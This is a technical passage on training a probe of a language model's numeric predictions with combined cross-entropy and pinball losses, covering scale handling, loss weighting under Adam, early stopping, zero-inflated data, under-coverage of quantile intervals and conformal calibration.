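The targets in the four synthetic datasets range from thousandths to thousands. The next table shows predictions that are 10% too low for a small target and a large one.

| | Target 0.005 | Target 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.0005 | 500 |
| Squared error | 0.00000025 | 250,000 |
| Pinball loss at the median | 0.00025 | 250 |
| Pinball loss after rescaling | 0.25 | 0.25 |

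Suppose a model's predictions are 10% too low for two targets, 5,000 and 0.005. The squared error is a trillion times larger for the first target than for the second. The pinball loss is only a million times larger, and its gradient at the output is the same for both. But the same weights still have to fit both targets, and a step of 0.1 in the output is negligible for 5,000 and twenty times the whole target for 0.005. If both targets are rescaled to 5, both errors become 0.5.

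Taking logarithms is the usual alternative, but it needs special treatment for zero and negative numbers. Piskorz and colleagues compared their probe with plain networks, both with and without logarithms, on the dataset with values between about −1 and 1. The plain networks predicted single numbers, not quantiles. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Target | Factorised probe | Plain network | Plain network, logarithms |
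|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer, digit by digit | 0.0150 | 0.0255 | 0.0400 |
| Mean answer | 0.0061 | 0.0092 | 0.0091 |
| Median answer | 0.0058 | 0.0100 | 0.0101 |

The factorised probe's error was 41%, 33% and 42% lower than the better plain network's. This dataset had the narrowest range, so the advantage may well be larger on the others. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the split, because the probe's second network gives it about twice as many weights. It also does not show how much the split helps with quantiles.

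### The boundary at a power of ten

The numbers 9.9 and 10.1 differ by 2%, but they have orders 0 and 1, and their rescaled values are 9.9 and 1.01. Combining the order of one with the rescaled value of the other gives an error of a factor of ten:

| | Rescaled value 9.9 | Rescaled value 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 9.9 | 1.01 |
| Order 1 | 99 | 10.1 |

The regressor can avoid this because it has a separate output for each order. If it learns to return about 10 for order 0 and about 1 for order 1, the prediction is about 10 whichever order the classifier picks. But if the quantile is equally likely to fall on either side of 10, the cross-entropy still averages at least 0.69, even though the quantile's value is known to within a few percent.

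Training does not fully encourage this behaviour, because the formula for single-number targets selects the regressor's output for the order that the classifier ranks first but divides the target by its true power of ten. If the true value is 10.1 and the classifier picks order 0, training moves the order-0 output, and therefore the prediction, toward 1.01. The classifier picked the right order more than 90% of the time, so this affects fewer than one example in ten, but many of those probably lie close to a boundary between orders.

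The probe's prediction is the average of its outputs for the three most probable orders, weighted by their probabilities. If two orders have outputs of 9.9 and 10.1 and probabilities of 49% each, this works well as long as the third order adds little. But if the remaining 2% goes to order 2 with a rescaled value of 1, it adds 0.02 × 100 = 2, and the prediction rises from about 10 to 11.8. When each quantile level has its own classifier, a classifier's mistake can also make quantiles cross. For example, if the 0.25 quantile is 9.5 and the median's classifier chooses order 0 with a rescaled value of 1.01, the median is 1.01, far below the 0.25 quantile.

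A designer could soften the boundary by applying the previous section's Gaussian-smoothed targets to log₁₀|y|. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the target probabilities for orders 0 and 1 would be 52% and 48% at |y| = 9.9, and 48% and 52% at |y| = 10.1. The designer could then train the regressor's outputs for both orders, each with the matching power of ten.

### Answers far from the quantile

The pinball term divides all 100 answers by the power of ten of a single quantile. Suppose 95 answers lie between 4 and 6, and the other five are about 0.03 because the language model misplaced the decimal point. The 0.025 quantile is then 0.03, so the answers are divided by 10⁻² and an answer of 5 becomes 500. Even if the scaled quantile, 3, is predicted perfectly, each such answer adds 0.025 × 497 = 12.4 to the loss. If all 100 answers had been between 4 and 6, the average loss at this level would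 have been about 0.02.

Dividing every answer by the same positive number preserves their order, so the loss is still minimized at the same quantile, divided by that number. Each of the 95 answers also contributes the same gradient, −0.025, whether it is 5 or 500.

The size of the loss is still misleading. Dividing by a small power of ten also gives this quantile extra weight, so training may prioritize precision that makes no practical difference to the interval.

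Values near zero cause a similar problem. Suppose the answers follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The median of 100 answers is typically about 0.06 away from zero, and its order depends on chance:

| Size of the sample median | Probability | Order | Average pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | 11% | −1 | 2 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 76% | −2 | 20 |
| Less than 0.01 | 13% | −3 | 200 |

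Even a perfect classifier would have an average cross-entropy of 0.71 here, though the distinction it draws moves the median by only a fraction of the spread. The pinball loss varies a hundredfold between sets of answers drawn from one distribution. Zero has no order of magnitude, since its logarithm is minus infinity, so the lowest class in the probe's settings, −3, has to include everything between −0.01 and 0.01 for the scheme to work.

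Time series models often avoid classes by normalising each series. Vilhes, Gasso and Alaya (2026), in *Does Normalization Choice Matter for Causal Large Time-Series Models?*, trained transformers with 300 million parameters on the pinball loss after subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Some versions then applied the inverse hyperbolic sine, ln(x + √(x² + 1)), which is nearly linear around zero and logarithmic for large values. It turns 0.005 into 0.005 and 5,000 into 9.2, and it also works for negative numbers. Because the function always increases, inverting it turns a predicted quantile into the same quantile of the untransformed value.

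The transform improved forecasts when its mean and standard deviation came from all the values up to that point in the series, but worsened forecasts when they came only from the beginning. Vilhes and colleagues also found that using statistics from the whole series, including its future, lowered the training loss but did not consistently improve forecasts. Normalising by the input series would also be a problem for a probe, because Piskorz and colleagues wanted to know whether the activations contain the size of the next number, and a normalised target would give the probe much of that answer in advance.

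### Units and gradients

Suppose a network predicts which vehicle a delivery needs and the median distance. The cross-entropy for the vehicle is 0.7, and the distance prediction is 0.4 km too short. In kilometres, the pinball loss is 0.2 and the total is 0.9. In metres, the pinball loss is 200 and the total is 200.7, so the cross-entropy is less than half a percent of the total.

The gradients of both losses at the outputs stay between −1 and 1 whatever the unit, but the unit affects the gradients that reach the trunk. If the distance is a weighted sum of the trunk's activations, q = w · h + b, the gradient at the activations is the output gradient times w. A head that predicts metres needs weights 1,000 times as large as one that predicts kilometres, so it sends gradients 1,000 times as large into the trunk. The head's weights may still be small at the start of training, and the imbalance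 grows as the head learns the scale.

The cross-entropy gradient also shrinks as the predictions improve. If the classifier gives the correct vehicle a probability of 99%, the gradient for that vehicle's raw score is −0.01. But the pinball gradient at the median stays at −0.5 or 0.5 for every example, however small the error. Late in training, the pinball term can therefore contribute most of the noise in the trunk's updates.

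Mixing pinball and squared errors raises the same issue. Rodrigues and Pereira's shared network for taxi data predicts the mean along with the quantiles. If the squared error trains the mean, counting pickups in hundreds instead of ones would divide that loss by 10,000 but the pinball losses by only 100.

Dividing the target by a fixed typical size, such as its standard deviation in the training data, removes the arbitrary unit. The probe does this separately for each example, using powers of ten.

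### When loss weights matter

The effect of a loss weight depends on the optimiser and on which layers the losses share. In plain gradient descent, the update is the learning rate times the gradient, so doubling the weight on one loss has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that loss.

Adam keeps a running average of each network weight's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second:

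step = learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

Multiplying the loss by a constant α multiplies the numerator and denominator of Adam's update by the same amount, so α cancels. Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* that this holds for each task's head but not for a shared trunk. They tested it with two heads that predicted the same depth in different units, trained on the absolute error, which is twice the pinball loss at the median. With the trunk frozen, changing the units changed the heads' updates under plain gradient descent but not under Adam. When the trunk was also trained, Adam's results depended on the units too.

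Suppose a weight in a shared trunk has a cross-entropy gradient of +0.2 and a pinball gradient of −0.1 when distance is measured in kilometres. The sum is +0.1, so the update lowers the weight. In metres, the pinball gradient is −100 and the sum is −99.8, so the update raises the weight. Adam keeps the step about the same size in both cases, but in metres the pinball term almost entirely determines its direction.

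If the cross-entropy and pinball terms each have their own network, there is no trade-off between them. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) reports that scaling a task's gradients is also ineffective when each task has its own Adam optimiser, and changes each task's learning rate instead.

Weight decay is the main exception. It pulls every network weight toward zero, which limits overfitting. When the optimiser adds the decay to the gradient, as in the original form of Adam with an L2 penalty, the total for a network weight θ is

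α × g + λ × θ = α × (g + (λ/α) × θ)

where g is the gradient of the unweighted loss and λ is the decay setting. The common factor α cancels in Adam, so a larger loss weight has the same effect as a smaller decay. Piskorz and colleagues list λ = 1.0 as an L2 penalty. With weights of 100 and 50, this is equivalent to a decay of 0.01 for the classifier and 0.02 for the regressor on the unweighted losses. Without the weights, the decay would be 50 to 100 times as strong relative to the data. Each network has about 17 million weights and as few as 14,400 training series, so this setting could matter a great deal. Some versions of Adam apply the decay separately from the gradient, and with those the loss weights would have no such effect.

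### Learned weights and gradient balancing

Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed in 2018 that the network should learn the loss weights during training. Each loss Lₜ gets a noise parameter σₜ, and the total is

Σₜ (Lₜ / (2σₜ²) + ln σₜ)

A large σ reduces the weight of a loss, and the logarithm stops σ from growing without bound. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives σ² = L, so the best weight is 1/(2L). A loss 1,000 times as large gets 1/1,000 of the weight, so the loss's unit cancels.

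*TRACE* (2026), which trains a model on electrocardiograms, uses this formula because its reconstruction loss is between 0.02 and 0.05 and its alignment loss is between 4 and 8. For losses of 0.035 and 6, the best weights would be 14.3 and 0.083, a ratio of 171.

With these weights, the gradient of each term is proportional to ∇L/L, so a 1% reduction in either loss counts the same. This suits losses that can both approach zero, but the pinball loss cannot when outcomes vary. A classifier that has nearly memorised its training examples might have a cross-entropy of 0.01, which would give that term a weight of 50, while a pinball loss of 0.5 would have a weight of 1. Answers far from the quantile would also raise the pinball loss and so reduce its weight, although they hardly change its unweighted gradient.

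Gradient steps may not bring σ to its best value quickly enough. Subedi (2026), in *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch*, multiplied the losses in a synthetic test by up to 1,000, and the average score with learned weights fell from 0.780 to 0.637. To compensate for a factor of 1,000, the logarithm of σ² has to change by ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam would need roughly 7,000 steps to do this, which probably explains part of the drop.

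Subedi proposed keeping the logarithm of σ² within a limited range around the current losses, and with this bound the score stayed between 0.777 and 0.784. The proof covers only the case where one factor multiplies all the losses, whereas switching from kilometres to metres changes only one of them. In a harder test with increasingly unequal task scales, every method got worse, with the bounded version falling by 27% and the original learned weights by 32%. The original weights scored higher when the tasks conflicted or had noisy data.

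GradNorm balances gradients instead of losses. As *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Multi-Task Bioacoustic Classification of Bird Species* (2026) describes it, the method measures the length of each task's weighted gradient on a chosen set of shared weights, then adjusts the loss weights to bring these lengths closer. It gives less weight to tasks that learn too quickly and more to tasks that lag behind.

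Guo, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared many such methods on image-analysis networks in *Revisit the Imbalance Optimization in Multi-task Learning*, with tasks including labelling every pixel and estimating depth. They also tried a simpler rule that sets each task's weight to the length of the summed gradient divided by the length of that task's own gradient. The table gives the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task. NYUD-v2 and PASCAL-Context are the datasets, ResNet-18 is a standard image network, and MTAN adds layers that select features for each task.

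| Test | Equal weights | Learned weights | GradNorm | Grid search | Gradient-length rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYUD-v2, ResNet-18 | −2.93% | −3.37% | −1.95% | −0.15% | +0.37% |
| PASCAL-Context, ResNet-18 | −4.04% | −4.15% | −3.38% | −2.64% | −2.38% |
| NYUD-v2, MTAN | +0.69% | −0.21% | +0.72% | +1.29% | +1.33% |
| PASCAL-Context, MTAN | −1.67% | −1.48% | −2.01% | −1.22% | −0.43% |

Learned weights did worse than equal weights in three of the four tests. GradNorm did better than equal weights in three, but neither method matched a grid search, which trains the network with many combinations of weights and keeps the best. The gradient-length rule slightly beat the grid search every time. The rule is a natural candidate for weighting a pinball term, because distant answers increase the loss but not its gradient. But none of these tests used a pinball loss at the outer levels, so the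 rule's advantage there is a conjecture.

The optimiser may matter as much as the weighting method. Elich and colleagues tested several weighting methods on street and indoor scenes, using both Adam and gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, in three of their four settings, equal weights produced a model that no other model beat on every measure.

With only two loss terms, a grid search also takes fairly little compute, since it only has to cover the ratio of the weights. Five ratios would take five training runs, and one run of the probe took at most four hours. The comparison has to use a measure that does not include the weights, such as the interval score, because changing a weight changes the total loss even if the predictions stay the same.

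### Joint or two-phase training

For single-number targets, Piskorz and colleagues first trained the classifier alone, then froze it and trained the regressor with squared error. This worked better than training both at once. For quantiles, training in two phases brought no significant improvement, so they trained the classifier and regressor jointly.

The loss formulas suggest a reason for the difference. The single-number formula selects the regressor's output for the order of magnitude that the classifier currently ranks first. In joint training, that choice keeps changing while the classifier learns, so the same example may train the order-0 output in one pass through the training data and the order-1 output in the next. Freezing the classifier fixes the choice. In the quantile loss, the order comes from the sampled answers. If the regressor's output is also the one for that order, the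 pinball term does not depend on the classifier. The two networks then share neither weights nor targets, so training them together gives the same result as training them in turn, apart from the timing.

When the classifier and regressor share a trunk, freezing it after the first phase limits the regressor to features that were useful for predicting the order of magnitude. For example, 21 and 89 have the same order of magnitude, so the first phase does little to make the trunk keep the information that distinguishes them. If the second phase continues to train the trunk, the classifier may get worse. Joint training avoids both problems but needs suitable loss weights.

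### Early stopping with two terms

A network that trains for too long starts to memorise noise in its training examples. Early stopping measures the loss on separate validation data after every epoch and keeps the saved copy of the network, or checkpoint, that had the lowest loss. Piskorz and colleagues trained for at most 600 epochs and stopped sooner if the validation loss had not improved for 200 epochs.

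A single checkpoint may not be best for every input. *Revisiting Tabular Deep Regression*, the Yandex comparison, tested this with a network trained on the pinball loss. The synthetic data followed a known function, with noise added only to the training targets, so the test error measured how well the network had recovered the function. In one version, some inputs had noisier targets than others. The network did relatively better on the noisier inputs before the epoch with the best overall validation error, and relatively better on the less noisy ones afterwards. It had begun to overfit the noisier inputs while it was still learning the others. This difference did not appear when the noise was the same for all inputs.

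The Yandex researchers then measured how much accuracy the compromise loses on the seven largest of their real datasets. They estimated the noise at each input with a separate model, divided the validation data into equal groups by noise level, and chose the best checkpoint for each group. The median reduction in root mean squared error was 0.18% with five groups and 0.114% with ten. Both versions won on three datasets and tied on the other four. Random groups of the same size gave no improvement, so the gain came from grouping by noise. It is much smaller than the 1.5% reduction from changing the optimiser in the same study. Ten groups may have gained less than five because each group has less validation data, which makes picking a poor checkpoint more likely.

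Keeping many checkpoints is impractical, so the paper also proposes a loss, AdaQR. It replaces each outcome with a bell curve around it, whose width the network predicts from the input. The curve is wider in noisy regions, which reduces the effect of any single outcome and should delay overfitting there. Across 28 datasets, AdaQR had a larger median gain over the squared error than the ordinary pinball loss did on all four networks, for example 0.97% against 0.39% on TabM. With AdaQR, choosing checkpoints by noise level also helped less than before, with a gain of 0.092% for five groups.

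These results concern the average of the quantiles. Like the other smoothed losses, AdaQR would make the predicted intervals too wide without a correction.

The same conflict could arise between a classifier and a regressor. If the order of magnitude is easy to learn and the rescaled value is hard, the classifier may start to overfit while the regressor is still improving. The Yandex experiments used one loss and compared regions of the input, so they do not show which of two losses would reach its best epoch first or how much a shared checkpoint would hurt performance.

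The loss weights also affect which epoch has the lowest total validation loss, even when the networks are separate and Adam cancels the weights in the updates. Suppose that between two epochs the validation cross-entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.33 and the pinball loss falls from 0.50 to 0.45. With equal weights, the total falls from 0.80 to 0.78, so the later epoch is better. With weights of 100 and 50, the total rises from 55 to 55.5, so the earlier epoch is better.

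The remedy is simple with separate networks, because a designer can track the two validation losses and save the best classifier and the best regressor from different epochs, without assigning inputs to groups. With a shared trunk, heads from different epochs would have been trained on different activations, so a combined checkpoint would need two copies of the trunk.

### Data with many zeros

Cross-entropy and the pinball loss are also useful together for predicting quantities that are often exactly zero, such as rainfall, insurance claims or tips. For tips, a classifier trained with cross-entropy predicts whether the tip is zero, and a quantile model trained with the pinball loss predicts its size among customers who do tip.

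*Bayesian quantile regression analysis for continuous data with a discrete component* (2015) traces this two-part approach to Cragg's 1971 work on purchases of durable goods. The 2015 paper uses quantile regression for the positive part and allows some zeros to be censored, meaning that the recorded zero hides an unobserved value. *A two-part finite mixture quantile regression model for semi-continuous longitudinal data* (2020) combines a logistic classifier with quantile regression on the logarithms of the positive values.

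Combining the two parts requires a change of quantile level. *A Semiparametric Quantile Single-Index Model for Zero-Inflated Outcomes* (2025) starts from the CDF:

F(y) = p₀ + (1 − p₀) × F₊(y)

Here p₀ is the probability of zero and F₊ is the CDF of the positive outcomes. Setting F(y) = τ and solving for F₊(y) gives the level to request from the positive part:

τ₊ = (τ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

If τ is at most p₀, the quantile is zero. With 30% zeros, the probe's seven levels become:

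| Overall level | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level in the positive part | Quantile is zero | Quantile is zero | Quantile is zero | 0.286 | 0.643 | 0.929 | 0.964 |

Suppose ten orders have tips of 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 20 dollars. The overall median is the fifth value, 2 dollars, which is the 0.286 quantile of the seven positive tips because two of the seven are at most 2. Without the conversion, we would use the median of the positive tips, 4 dollars, which is twice the overall median.

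The required level depends on p₀, which differs between customers. A positive part trained at the single level 0.286 would give the correct median only for customers with a 30% chance of leaving nothing. The model therefore needs either a dense set of levels, with interpolation between them, or a network that takes the level as an input.

Errors in the classifier affect the central levels most. If it predicts 25% zeros instead of 30%, the level for the overall median rises from 0.286 to 0.333, while the level for the 0.975 quantile rises only from 0.964 to 0.967. When τ is close to p₀, a small error can also decide whether the predicted quantile is zero. *A Semiparametric Quantile Single-Index Model for Zero-Inflated Outcomes* assumes that the lowest positive quantiles approach zero, which makes the change gradual. With a minimum tip of one dollar, the predicted quantile would instead jump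 from $0 to $1.

Every example trains the classifier, but only positive outcomes enter the pinball loss. Averaging the pinball loss over the whole batch instead of over the positive outcomes therefore multiplies its weight by the fraction of positive outcomes, which is 0.7 with 30% zeros and 0.05 with 95% zeros. If the two parts share a trunk, this changes the balance between them as an explicit loss weight would.

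## Checking and correcting coverage

Models trained with the pinball loss often produce prediction intervals that contain too few new outcomes, especially when a model has many parameters for each training example or the new inputs differ from the training data. Designers can correct average coverage with a small set of held-out outcomes, but getting coverage right for each kind of input is much harder.

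### Measuring coverage

Designers measure coverage on outcomes that played no part in training, and the result depends partly on which outcomes happened to be in the test set. If the true coverage is c and the n test outcomes are independent, the standard error of the measured coverage is

√(c(1 − c)/n)

For a 95% interval and 1,000 outcomes, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 0.0069, or about 0.7 percentage points. The measured coverage of a correct model would usually lie between 93.6% and 96.4%, so 92% is a cause for concern but 94% is not. With only 100 outcomes, the standard error is 2.2 points, and a result of 92% could easily be due to chance.

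Counting the misses at each end of an interval separately reveals errors that total coverage can hide. A central 95% interval should leave out about 25 of 1,000 outcomes at each end, give or take 5. If 48 outcomes lie above the interval and 2 lie below it, the coverage is exactly 95%, but both ends are too low. A planner who relies on the upper end would see outcomes exceed it almost twice as often as expected.

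### Right on average, wrong for both groups

Suppose a delivery model issues 1,000 intervals at 95%, 800 for dry evenings and 200 for rainy ones.

| Deliveries | Number | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 800 | 784 | 98% |
| Rain | 200 | 166 | 83% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Coverage is exactly right on average but wrong in both groups. The intervals for dry weather are wider than necessary, while those for rainy weather miss 17% of deliveries instead of 5%. A model that underestimates how much rain increases the spread would produce this pattern.

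Marginal coverage is the coverage over all inputs, and conditional coverage is the coverage for a given kind of input. Smaller groups give noisier measurements. With 200 rainy deliveries and a 95% target, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so measured coverage of 83% is clearly too low. But a designer who measures ten such groups from a perfect model and reports the worst will find about 92.6% on average, by chance. The designer therefore has to identify the worst group on one set of outcomes and measure its coverage on another.

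### The probe on synthetic and real series

In the tests by Piskorz and colleagues, the coverage of the probe's intervals was close to nominal on the four synthetic datasets. The 95% intervals contained 95.4% to 96.1% of the language model's sampled answers, the 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3%, and the 50% intervals contained 48.2% to 52.7%.

These averages probably hide differences between series. The smallest-scale test set has about 1,800 series with 100 answers each. If all 180,000 answers were independent, the standard error at the 95% level would be 0.05 points, but the reported standard error is 0.2. If that error was calculated across series, the coverage of individual series has a standard deviation of about 8 points. With perfect intervals, it would be about 2 points, because each series has only 100 answers.

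The probe did worse on real data. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 series from 31 datasets, such as monthly air passenger counts, and compared three ways of training.

| Training data | Test data | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the series, from all 31 datasets | The other 20% of the series | 88.5% |
| 80% of the datasets | Datasets left out of training | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | Real series | 67.7% |

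The probe trained only on synthetic series missed 32.3% of the answers, more than three times the intended share. Piskorz and colleagues suspect that scale is the main reason. The answers to the real series range from thousandths to tens of trillions, while the synthetic values stop at about 10,000, so the probe's classifier has no category for numbers in the millions. The predicted medians were still good on some of the real datasets.

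Smaller changes reduced coverage less. A probe trained only on series of 10 to 20 numbers had slightly worse coverage on shorter and longer series than a probe trained on series of 3 to 40. The method also worked on other language models after retraining. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, the 90% intervals covered 87.3% to 89.3% of the answers.

### Why the width gives no warning

The width of a predicted interval reflects how much outcomes varied at similar inputs in training, not how many such inputs there were or whether there were any.

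Suppose a delivery company trains two networks on trips of up to 8 km. Their predictions nearly agree within that range, because the pinball loss penalises either network for straying from the data. For a trip of 30 km, one predicts 60 to 70 minutes and the other 50 to 140. Their training losses are equal, so training cannot favour the wider interval, and a user with only the first network would see a confident forecast. Ye and colleagues warn that QUTCC, their network for restoring noisy images, may wrongly predict low uncertainty for rare events or for data unlike its training set.

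A designer therefore needs a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. One option is to train several networks from different random starts and flag the inputs where their quantiles disagree, as the two delivery networks do at 30 km. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the networks may extrapolate in the same wrong way. If outcomes from the new setting are available, a few hundred are enough to detect a drop in coverage as large as the probe's.

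### Why fitted quantiles cover too little

Coverage also tends to be too low on inputs similar to the training data. A fitted quantile is too high for some inputs and too low for others, and the effects on coverage do not cancel. Suppose the outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, whose 0.975 quantile is 1.96, and a model predicts 2.46 for half of the inputs and 1.46 for the other half. Then 99.3% of outcomes fall below the prediction in the first half and 92.8% in the second, an average of 96.0% instead of 97.5%. With errors of the same size at the lower end, the 95% interval contains only 92.1% of outcomes.

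Coverage falls because outcomes become sparser away from the median. Lowering the prediction by 0.5 uncovers 4.7% of outcomes, while raising it by 0.5 covers only 1.8% more. Measuring coverage on the training data doesn't reveal the shortfall, because the model was fitted to those data.

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, calculated the size of this effect for linear models. They assumed normally distributed inputs, a true quantile that is itself linear, and noise that does not depend on the inputs. With d inputs and n training examples, and a small ratio d/n, the share of new outcomes below the fitted τ quantile is approximately

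τ − (τ − 1/2) × d/n

At level 0.9 with ten examples per input variable (d/n = 0.1), the expected coverage is 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.86. The bias does not depend on the shape of the noise, and it disappears at the median. Quantiles below the median err in the other direction, by the same amount as the matching quantiles above it. At the same d/n, each end of a 95% interval would miss about 7.25% of outcomes instead of 2.5%, so the interval would cover about 85.5%.

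Bai and colleagues traced the bias mainly to errors in the weights. Errors in the constant term can raise or lower coverage, depending on the noise, but errors in the weights lower it in proportion to their squared size, which is typically of order d/n. They proved the result about weights for a broader class of data, at levels above 0.75. When there are many more inputs than examples, a linear model can fit every training outcome exactly, and about half of new outcomes fall below its prediction, whatever quantile level it was trained for.

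The formula closely matched simulations with 100 inputs when d/n was small. On real medical spending data, a linear model trained on five examples per input had 87.2% coverage at level 0.9, closer to the target than the 82% the formula predicted.

The losses in coverage were much larger for neural networks. Bai and colleagues trained four kinds of model at level 0.9 on six datasets, four of which appear below. The networks had two hidden layers with 64 or 512 units each. In the last column, training changed only the output layer.

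| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs | Linear | 64 units | 512 units | 512 units, output layer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime rates | 1,599 | 100 | 88.6% | 76.5% | 63.1% | 87.9% |
| School results | 1,728 | 39 | 89.5% | 83.1% | 69.7% | 88.1% |
| Medical spending | 12,524 | 139 | 90.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 89.2% |
| Bike rentals | 8,708 | 18 | 89.6% | 88.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% |

Coverage fell as the number of trained weights grew, and it fell least on the dataset with the most examples per input. Zhao and colleagues found a related pattern across 81 datasets and 12 methods. Of the dataset properties they measured, size and number of examples per input were most strongly associated with coverage errors.

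### Adjusting the level and the regularisation

*Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) develops corrections for linear models. In one of its simulations, with 300 examples and 90 inputs, more than 20% of outcomes fell above the fitted 0.9 quantile, instead of the intended 10%. The formula from Bai and colleagues gives 22% for this case.

A simple correction is to train at a higher level than the one required. Setting the formula equal to the target τ, and solving for the level to use in training, gives

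adjusted level = (τ − κ/2) / (1 − κ), where κ = d/n

For τ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the adjusted level is 0.85/0.9 = 0.944. Gibbs and colleagues print a version, which they credit to Bai and colleagues, with 1 − κ/2 in the denominator. That version gives 0.895, which would lower the coverage further.

The formula relies on idealised data, so Gibbs and colleagues choose the level by leave-one-out validation instead. For each example, they fit the model to all the others and check whether the example's outcome falls below the prediction. They then pick the level at which the share of outcomes below the prediction is closest to the target.

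Computing leave-one-out coverage directly takes n fits for each candidate level, one per training example. Gibbs and colleagues prove that one fit per level is enough. Solving a quantile regression also gives each training example a number called a dual variable, which lies between −(1 − τ) and τ. Apart from ties, this number is negative exactly when the model fitted without that example would have covered it.

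In simulations with a target level of 0.9, adjusting the training level restored coverage when the ratio of inputs to training examples (d/n) was at most 0.1. At higher ratios, coverage was too low even with a training level just below 1. A model with many inputs can make predictions that are above every training outcome but below many new ones.

Gibbs and colleagues therefore add ridge regularisation, an L2 penalty that shrinks the weights and reduces the errors that cause under-coverage. Regularisation alone can restore coverage, but it then has to shrink the weights more than is good for accuracy. Adjusting both the regularisation and the quantile level gave the smallest errors in the weights at every ratio tested. Several combinations of the two can reach the target coverage, so the method picks the one whose misses are least related to any single input.

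Another version adjusts the constant term instead of the level, again with ridge regularisation. The tests on real data used 400 training examples with up to 99 inputs to predict crime rates, and 200 examples with up to 55 inputs to predict how often news articles were shared. Ordinary quantile regression covered too few outcomes as the number of inputs grew, while both corrections kept the coverage of 90% intervals at the nominal level. They also had the shortest intervals of the methods with correct coverage. An earlier randomised method produced intervals up to twice as long.

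The leave-one-out shortcut depends on a linear model and a convex loss. For a neural network, leave-one-out validation would take a separate training run for every example, so designers usually set some data aside.

### Conformal calibration step by step

Conformal calibration corrects the intervals of any trained model with held-out outcomes. Romano, Patterson and Candès proposed the version for quantile predictions in 2019. For a 95% interval and 199 held-out deliveries, it works as follows:

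1. Predict the 0.025 and 0.975 quantiles for each held-out delivery.
2. Compute how far each outcome lies outside its interval, as the larger of (lower end − outcome) and (outcome − upper end). The result is negative if the outcome is inside.
3. Sort the 199 distances and take number ⌈0.95 × (199 + 1)⌉ = 190, counting from the smallest. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. Subtract this distance from the lower end of every new interval and add it to the upper end.

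| Predicted interval | Outcome | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 17 to 65 minutes | 70 | 5 |
| 17 to 65 minutes | 60 | −5 |
| 14 to 30 minutes | 12 | 2 |
| 14 to 30 minutes | 28 | −2 |

Suppose 175 of the 199 outcomes, or 88%, fell inside their intervals. The other 24 distances are positive, and the 190th smallest overall is the 15th smallest of these. If it is 3 minutes, an interval of 17 to 65 minutes becomes 14 to 68. If 196 outcomes had fallen inside, the 190th distance would have been negative and every interval would have narrowed. (The formulas for this method in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* contain a misprint, with the lower quantile in place of the upper one.)

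The rule works because a new delivery is like the held-out ones, so its distance is equally likely to take any of the 200 positions in the combined order. The new outcome falls inside its adjusted interval when that position is 190 or lower, which happens with probability 190/200 = 95%. For N held-out outcomes and a target of 1 − α, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, without ties, less than 1 − α + 1/(N + 1). A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out outcomes. With only 18, the 19th smallest distance that the rule requires doesn't exist, so the interval has to be infinite.

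### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of outcomes, even if the original quantiles are poor, but a bad model will produce very wide intervals. The guarantee also has several limits.

The coverage guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. With 199 held-out outcomes, true coverage after calibration has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points across sets, so a model calibrated for 95% coverage may well cover 93%. The standard deviation falls to 0.7 points with 1,000 outcomes and 0.3 with 5,000.

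The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the held-out and new outcomes is equally likely. This assumption fails if the company expands to a new city or the roads change. Held-out synthetic series would therefore give no guarantee for the probe on real ones. Similarly, 100 answers to one series are not equivalent to answers from 100 series, so a designer could use one answer from each held-out series. The held-out data must also be separate from the data used for early stopping, since choosing a checkpoint adapts the model to the data used to choose it.

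Calibration corrects only the total coverage. The misses may still fall mostly at one end, although a designer can calibrate each end separately, using the 195th smallest of its 199 one-sided distances. More importantly, the method adds the same number of minutes to every interval. In the example with dry and rainy evenings, average coverage was already 95%, so the correction would be close to zero and coverage would stay wrong for both groups.

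### Extensions aimed at local coverage

The simplest extension calibrates each group separately, which gives every group its own guarantee but leaves less data for each correction. With 40 rainy deliveries among the held-out ones, the correction is the 39th smallest of their distances, and the true coverage in rain varies by about 3.4 points from one set of 40 to another. Finer groups have fewer examples, so their coverage varies more. If an input occurs only once, there is nothing to calibrate on, so any claim about its coverage has to rest on assumptions about similar inputs.

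*Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, from July 2026, replaces separate corrections for each group with one that varies smoothly. Its networks approximate slow calculations of how often particle collisions produce a given result. High-energy collisions are rare in the data, and the 68% intervals covered far too few of them. In a test without added noise, ordinary conformal calibration made this worse. The intervals for common collisions were too wide, so the method narrowed every interval, including those already too narrow.

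The new method, FALCON, places ten windows along the energy range and computes a conformal correction from 100 fresh outcomes in each window. It interpolates between these corrections, then calibrates once more with a single constant, which restores the guarantee on average coverage. Coverage stayed close to 68% at all energies with enough test data to measure it.

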